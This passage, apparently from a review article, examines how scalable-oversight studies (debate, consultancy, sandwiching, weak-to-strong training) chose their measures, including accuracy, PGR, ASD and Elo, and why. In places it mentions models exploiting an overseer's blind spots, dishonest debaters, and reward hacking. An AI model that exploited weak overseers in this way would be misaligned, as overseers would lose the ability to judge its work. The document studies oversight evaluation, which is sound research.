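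*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* scores debates by how they change judges' existing beliefs. Suppose two methods each raise the number of correct judges from 50 to 65 out of 100. The first corrects 15 judges and misleads none, while the second corrects 30 and misleads 15. Both methods produce the same accuracy, but the second is a much riskier way to inform people.

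The study also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. For example, someone who learns from a debate about 1970s American policy that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about one that crashed in 2000. Accuracy on the related questions was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When the rankings disagree

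In the Codenames experiment, two measures ranked the same pair of methods differently. Direct scoring had the better final performance. When the overseer had no flaws, the model trained with direct scoring reached a true score of about 3.3, while the model trained with consultancy reached about 3.1 despite training for twice as many steps. Consultancy was more resistant to exploitation, and it needed only 4.5 comparisons per clue from the overseer instead of 9.

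A developer with a careful overseer should prefer direct scoring. Consultancy is better if the overseer is likely to miss things and the model is likely to take advantage of that. The developer cannot learn from the experiment which situation to expect.

Plain accuracy is simpler than the alternatives. It requires only the verdicts and an answer key, so anyone can recalculate it, and readers can understand it without a theory of how models behave. ASD requires models that lie realistically on request, Elo estimates depend on a trend continuing beyond the models tested, and selective accuracy requires someone to choose a confidence threshold. A mistake in any of these could be harder to notice than a mistake in counting correct answers.

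The critics' examples may also overstate the weaknesses of accuracy as a measure. When two copies of a model debate and write their arguments at the same time, ASD measures the same thing as the judge's score, because the judge reads the same arguments whichever side the model takes. The OpenTrust objection applies to procedures in which the model chooses what to argue for. In those procedures, accuracy depends partly on how honest the model already is, and it could fall sharply if the model changed.

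Researchers could avoid choosing between some of these measures by publishing every verdict with the judge's confidence and the correct answer. Others could then calculate accuracy, MCC and selective accuracy from the same data, although measuring ASD for a consultancy or testing for exploitation would usually require new experiments.

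## Why researchers chose these measures

Researchers usually explain their choice of test, if only in a footnote or an appendix, and some discuss it more candidly in talks and online comments. These explanations are better evidence of their motives than the number of papers that use a test, although researchers may present a practical choice as a principled one.

### Twelve studies and their reasons

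The table samples experiments from 2022 to 2026 and favours studies that introduced a measure or gave a clear reason for using one. It therefore shows reasons researchers give, but not how common each one is. It underrepresents studies that adopted a measure without comment, where habit may have mattered most.

Most of the tasks are familiar. An exception is the task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where the weak supervisor learns from one kind of data and then labels another, such as deliberately corrupted photographs.

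| Study | Task | Floor | Ceiling | Score | Stated reason | Threshold for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | MMLU; QuALITY in five minutes | Person alone; model alone | Published expert estimates | Accuracy, calibration error | Existing datasets on which a model could help people | Method works on the first attempt |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | QuALITY, hidden text | Guessing | Debaters' check of the answer key | Accuracy | Prior knowledge rarely helps with fiction | Close to expert accuracy |
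| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | QuALITY, hidden text | Blind judge | None required | Accuracy, Elo | More likely to work with current models | Better than a blind judge |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Language tasks, chess, chatbot preferences | Weak model | Strong model trained on correct labels | PGR | Allows repeated experiments now on a future problem | None |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | QuALITY, hidden text | Blind judge | Judge with the story | Accuracy, PGR | Judge has to rely on the debaters | None |
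| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nine tasks, including QuALITY | Judge alone | Judge with the text, if there is one | Accuracy | Comparison with earlier work; more kinds of ability gap | Significantly better than the judge alone |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | QuALITY, hidden text | Guessing; consultancy | None | Accuracy, win rate | Follows earlier debate studies | Accuracy rises as debaters improve |
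| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | School mathematics | Judge alone | None | Agent score difference | Can compare any oversight methods | None |
| Shi and colleagues, 2025 | School and competition mathematics | Small chat model | Large model trained on correct solutions | Accuracy, PGR | "Commonly adopted criterion" | None |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2025 | Tasks including corrupted photographs | Weak model | Strong model trained on correct labels | PGR | Extends the original experiment | PGR close to 1 |
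| Anthropic, 2026 | Chat preferences | Weak model | Strong model trained on correct labels | PGR | One objective score | None |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Programming and grid puzzles | Consultancy | None | Macro-F1 | Accuracy rewards judges who always give the same verdict | None |

Six of the twelve studies describe something like a threshold for success, but the thresholds differ. In the study by Khan and colleagues, for example, the GPT-4-Turbo judge easily beat a blind judge but fell well short of expert accuracy, a result that would meet one study's standard but not another's.

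Researchers also chose some thresholds to answer a narrower question than whether oversight works. Ansh Radhakrishnan listed criteria for going ahead with training. The debater had to argue sensibly for both answers, its Elo rating had to rise when researchers picked the most convincing of several drafts, and the judge had to beat a blind judge. These criteria were meant to show whether a model as capable as Claude 2 was good enough for debate research, so a model could meet them all even if debate were a poor way to supervise AI.

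The closest thing to a common standard in the debate studies is that judges should become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. This trend is important because the debaters that matter most will be more capable than today's. Arnesen and colleagues made it their main test, and Kenton and colleagues call it a key objective of scalable oversight. Julian Michael, the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described studies of it as "exactly what we want to see".

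Researchers agree less about what to conclude when the trend is missing. Radhakrishnan looked for it in 2023 and found no strong effect, but doubted that this should count much against debate, since the models' limited abilities were the more likely cause. Given the later results, that may well have been right. But if a missing trend can never count against a method, the trend is an incomplete test of that method.

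*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* treats a bad score more seriously. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. The paper counts these cases as failures and cites them as its reason for developing a new method. This is consistent with a belief that PGR measures something important, though the failures also helped make the case for the proposed method.

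### Finding a test that worked

In the same talk, Michael said it was "actually quite difficult to come up with repeatable test settings" for sandwiching, and called reading comprehension a common proxy. One difficulty is that a person who has judged a debate about a story knows part of the plot, and is no longer a blind judge of other questions about it. Michael and colleagues therefore let each participant judge only one question per story, and Khan and colleagues used each story only once in their tests with people. QuALITY has enough stories to make this possible, and its answers have already been checked.

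Khan and colleagues did not start with hidden stories. Dan Valentine, the co-author who replied to Greenblatt, wrote that they moved to QuALITY after trying other settings for a few weeks, and an appendix to their paper describes what went wrong:

- When GPT-4 was both debater and judge and nobody had extra information, debate gave worse results than simpler methods on nine of ten datasets. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.
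- On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case.
- When Claude 2 judged debates between more capable GPT-4 debaters, it did no better than when it answered alone.

Debate helped in the setup where the story was hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues chose that setup partly for this reason. This is a stronger form of convenience than using existing labels, because the result itself influenced the choice of test. Trying several settings and keeping the one where a method succeeds shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. Khan and colleagues were open about this and published the failures.

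Researchers also had reasons to hide the text that did not depend on the result. A judge that can see the whole text may ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, and researchers would then learn little about debate. Hiding the text prevents this and lets them use the most capable model available as the judge. Weaker judges were easily distracted by trivial points, which made it hard to tell whether a change to the debate had helped.

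The stories also made dishonest debaters less likely to concede. Models trained with RLHF often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, especially in mathematics, where it is hard to write a convincing proof of something false. This inflated judge accuracy, because the judge only had to notice which side had given up. A long story contains quotations that seem to support either answer, and QuALITY's readers had already marked the most tempting wrong one. To avoid rewarding concessions, Khan and colleagues recommend developing debaters by their Elo rating rather than by judge accuracy, even though they ultimately want to improve accuracy.

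Kenton and colleagues are unusually explicit about their practical reasons. They list "comparison to existing work" as a reason for using QuALITY. They included BoolQ because its short articles allow faster experiments, though they note that a judge may not need the article at all. They used MMLU partly because it was a familiar benchmark. They replaced human judges with models to reduce costs and work faster.

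The researchers ran nine tasks because they thought hidden information, though convenient to test, was too narrow. The gap between people and future AI systems will probably include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they wanted experiments to cover more of these differences. Convenience also affected which tasks they chose.

In their sandwiching study, Bowman and colleagues made a similar tradeoff. They recommended starting with a fixed model and an answer key, then removing these simplifications once it was clearer which methods were promising. Most later debate experiments kept both simplifications.

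### One objective score

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its April 2026 experiment partly because it has "a single, objective measure of success". An automated researcher needs a score it can get hundreds of times without waiting for a person, and PGR is such a score. Anthropic adds that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The weak and strong models had to be far apart in performance and small enough to train quickly, and the weak model had to do better than guessing.

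Anthropic also had another reason to study weak-to-strong supervision, as it hoped to use the resulting methods to train agents on work with no clear score. This reason would have applied even if PGR had been awkward to calculate, so the choice of problem and the choice of score had partly different motives.

Other researchers who use PGR give less thought to the choice. Lang and colleagues present the original three training runs as an established procedure and cite later papers that used it. Shi and colleagues call PGR a commonly adopted criterion. They also used ready-made chat models as supervisors, partly to simplify the work. This kept the formula the same but made the floor depend on how a company had trained its chatbot.

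### Paying for a harder test

In 2023, some of the people who relied most on QuALITY paid for new questions even though they already had a usable dataset, which suggests that convenience doesn't fully explain researchers' choices. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman explains that the length of a debate about a story is limited because each turn reveals more quotations, and eventually the judge could read the whole story and ignore the arguments. The judges also have to stay off the internet, where the stories are freely available, although a real overseer would want to look things up.

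GPQA was meant to remove both limits. People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field confirmed that they could answer them. Experts in other fields did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. A judge could therefore have plenty of time and full internet access but still need the debaters. David Rein led the project at New York University (NYU) while also working on the human debate study.

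The models were then the obstacle. GPT-4 with web search answered only 39% of GPQA questions correctly, and Bowman said that current models were not good enough to debate them. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA the following year, both with and without an article explaining the answer. So researchers who knew of a better task built it despite its price, but had to wait for models that could do it.

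In 2026, Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels, so they chose the hardest tasks they could find on which a program could check the answer. They think better oversight is most needed for work that no program can check, such as designing an experiment, but they say their results might not carry over to it. A dataset can be too hard for one generation of models and too easy for the next, so it may be a good oversight test only briefly.

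### The same people

The debate experiments come from a small, closely connected group. Bowman's research group at NYU created QuALITY. Alicia Parrish, one of the dataset's authors, led the two 2022 studies in which debate did not help human judges, and Bowman co-authored both. Bowman was also first author of Anthropic's sandwiching study and co-authored the papers by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues. The 2023 paper by Michael and colleagues lists Bowman at both NYU and Anthropic.

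Radhakrishnan worked on both the study by Khan and colleagues and Anthropic's 2023 update. The update followed a research plan that Bowman and Tamera Lanham had drafted for NYU and Anthropic. Michael and Rein co-wrote both the human debate study and the later study on training debaters. Of the six experiments in the table that use QuALITY, only the one by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind shares no author with any of the others. Kenton's team still based its setups and prompts on those of Khan and colleagues wherever possible.

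The teams also reused each other's data. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater on transcripts of people from the NYU study and of GPT-4 from Khan and colleagues' study, and trained their judge on the human verdicts from both. Valentine reports that Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the NYU transcripts. It judged debates more accurately than consultancies and agreed with the human judges more often on debates. A team that switched to another dataset would have lost all of this material and the ability to compare its results directly.

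Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote the OpenAI paper that introduced PGR in 2023, then moved to Anthropic and worked on its automated study in April 2026. Kirchner also co-wrote the August study, which used a similar fraction. But PGR has spread further beyond its original authors than the hidden-text experiment has. Shi and colleagues, for example, worked at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute and shared no authors with the OpenAI team.

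These connections make repeated use weaker evidence of agreement among researchers. One person choosing QuALITY in three papers is closer to one decision than to three. This doesn't mean the choice was careless. Bowman, who had the most to gain from the dataset's success, gave one of the clearest accounts of its limits.

### What the studies have in common

All the studies have a weak overseer, a more capable or better-informed system, and correct answers that the overseer is not supposed to use. Several researchers relate this design to sandwiching. Michael and colleagues call their experiment a variant in which human debaters stand in for a future AI system. Kenton and colleagues say they use a simplified form with models as judges. Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles sandwiching, with models in place of novices and experts.

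Researchers disagree about how better oversight and weak-to-strong training fit together. Burns and colleagues describe their aim as "generalizing beyond human supervision" instead of improving it. Suppose a reviewer approves a program with a security flaw. A better oversight method would help the reviewer find the flaw. Researchers using weak-to-strong training would accept the reviewer's errors as a condition of the experiment, leave the mistake in the data, and hope that the model learned to write secure code anyway.

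Other papers relate weak-to-strong generalization to scalable oversight differently. Kenton and colleagues list weak-to-strong generalization among the oversight proposals that sandwiching could test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead describe scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic calls its weak-to-strong experiment a proxy for scalable oversight.

Burns and colleagues disagree with Bowman and colleagues about substance as well as vocabulary. They place the 2022 sandwiching study among experiments in which people supervised current models without addressing the core challenges of superhuman ones. Bowman and colleagues had presented sandwiching as a way to gain experience with many of those challenges. Both teams thought researchers should create an artificial gap in ability, but they disagreed about which gap resembles the real problem.

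### Cooperation without agreement

Sociologists and statisticians have described how people can share a tool before they agree on what it means. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum depended on scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from it. These groups cooperated through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing.

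Maps of California were one example. The amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state. Standard forms were another kind of boundary object. A collector could fill in where and when an animal was caught without knowing what theory the scientist would use the record to test.

PGR requires a floor, a result and a ceiling, but researchers can choose how to obtain each one. One team sets the floor with a model trained on correct labels, another with a ready-made chatbot, and Khan and colleagues with a judge who hasn't read the story. Sandwiching is even more flexible. In his talk, Michael proposed "specification sandwiching", which keeps the outline of the original proposal but changes nearly all the details. A person starts with a naive idea of what they want, and an AI system helps them work out what they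 would want on reflection. There is no answer key, and the person judges success by looking back on their earlier request.

David Donoho (2017) gives a different account in *50 Years of Data Science*. Under what he calls the common task framework, competitors receive the same public training data and try to predict the same thing, and a referee scores their entries on hidden test data. Donoho credits the linguist Mark Liberman with identifying its importance in research on speech recognition and machine translation, where American government funders used it to tell real progress from impressive claims. Competitors may disagree completely about how language works, but they have to accept the score, and error rates tend to fall year after year.

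Anthropic's April 2026 experiment fits this description well, with the scoring server as the referee. But the agents were copies of one model and shared their findings, so the experiment was more like a common task within a single laboratory than a contest between schools of thought.

The wider record fits the idea of boundary objects better. The debate researchers shared a dataset, but no outside party scored the results. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues drew questions from QuALITY's training and development sets, while Bowman and colleagues used the validation set because they needed to read the questions. Each team chose its own questions, time limits, judges and baselines, and scored its own results, so nobody could track whether errors fell across successive entries to the same test. Elasky and colleagues, trying to make sense of the mixed findings on debate, say that differences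 in protocol, task and judge make direct comparison difficult.

The idea of boundary objects also fits imperfectly. Star and Griesemer were explaining how people with very different jobs managed to work together, whereas many of the debate researchers were colleagues who could ask one another for transcripts. That is enough to explain their shared use of QuALITY. The idea is more useful for sandwiching and PGR, which unconnected groups have adopted and adapted. It explains why such measures can last, since groups can use them without first settling what counts as successful oversight.

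### Whether the newer measures caught on

Several researchers proposed new measures in 2025, but so far other groups seem to have discussed them more than used them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released software for calculating the agent score difference (ASD), their measure of how well a method rewards honesty. A few months later, Recchia and colleagues described the ASD and Sudhir and colleagues' criticism of consultancy, but reported their own results as accuracy. Elasky and colleagues cited Engels and colleagues' finding that debate did better than the other oversight games, but did not rate their own overseers as Engels and colleagues had.

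Some newer work makes accuracy part of the theory. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes that accuracy always rises with capability for both judges and advisers, so a weaker judge is one who is right less often when answering alone. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it excludes a judge who knows less than an adviser but is better at spotting a bad argument. Elasky and colleagues found that this skill mattered more than the ability to solve the problem.

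The criticism of consultancy has had more influence than ASD, although it began earlier. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that consultancy was probably an easy baseline to beat, and Arnesen and colleagues had introduced stronger versions. Elasky and colleagues credit the 2024 work for their decision to let the consultant defend its own answer, so they would probably have made this change without ASD.

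Elo ratings were common before 2025 and still are. Radhakrishnan, Khan and colleagues, and Arnesen and colleagues all used them to rank debaters. But other groups have not adopted the method of predicting when oversight will fail from separate ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee.

It is still early, since an experiment already under way could easily have missed a measure published in 2025. ASD also adds nothing for someone who studies only debates with simultaneous turns. But the researchers who moved away from accuracy in 2026 used standard classification scores instead of the purpose-built alternatives. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Any machine learning researcher would recognise both scores, and both can be calculated from the verdicts and an answer key.
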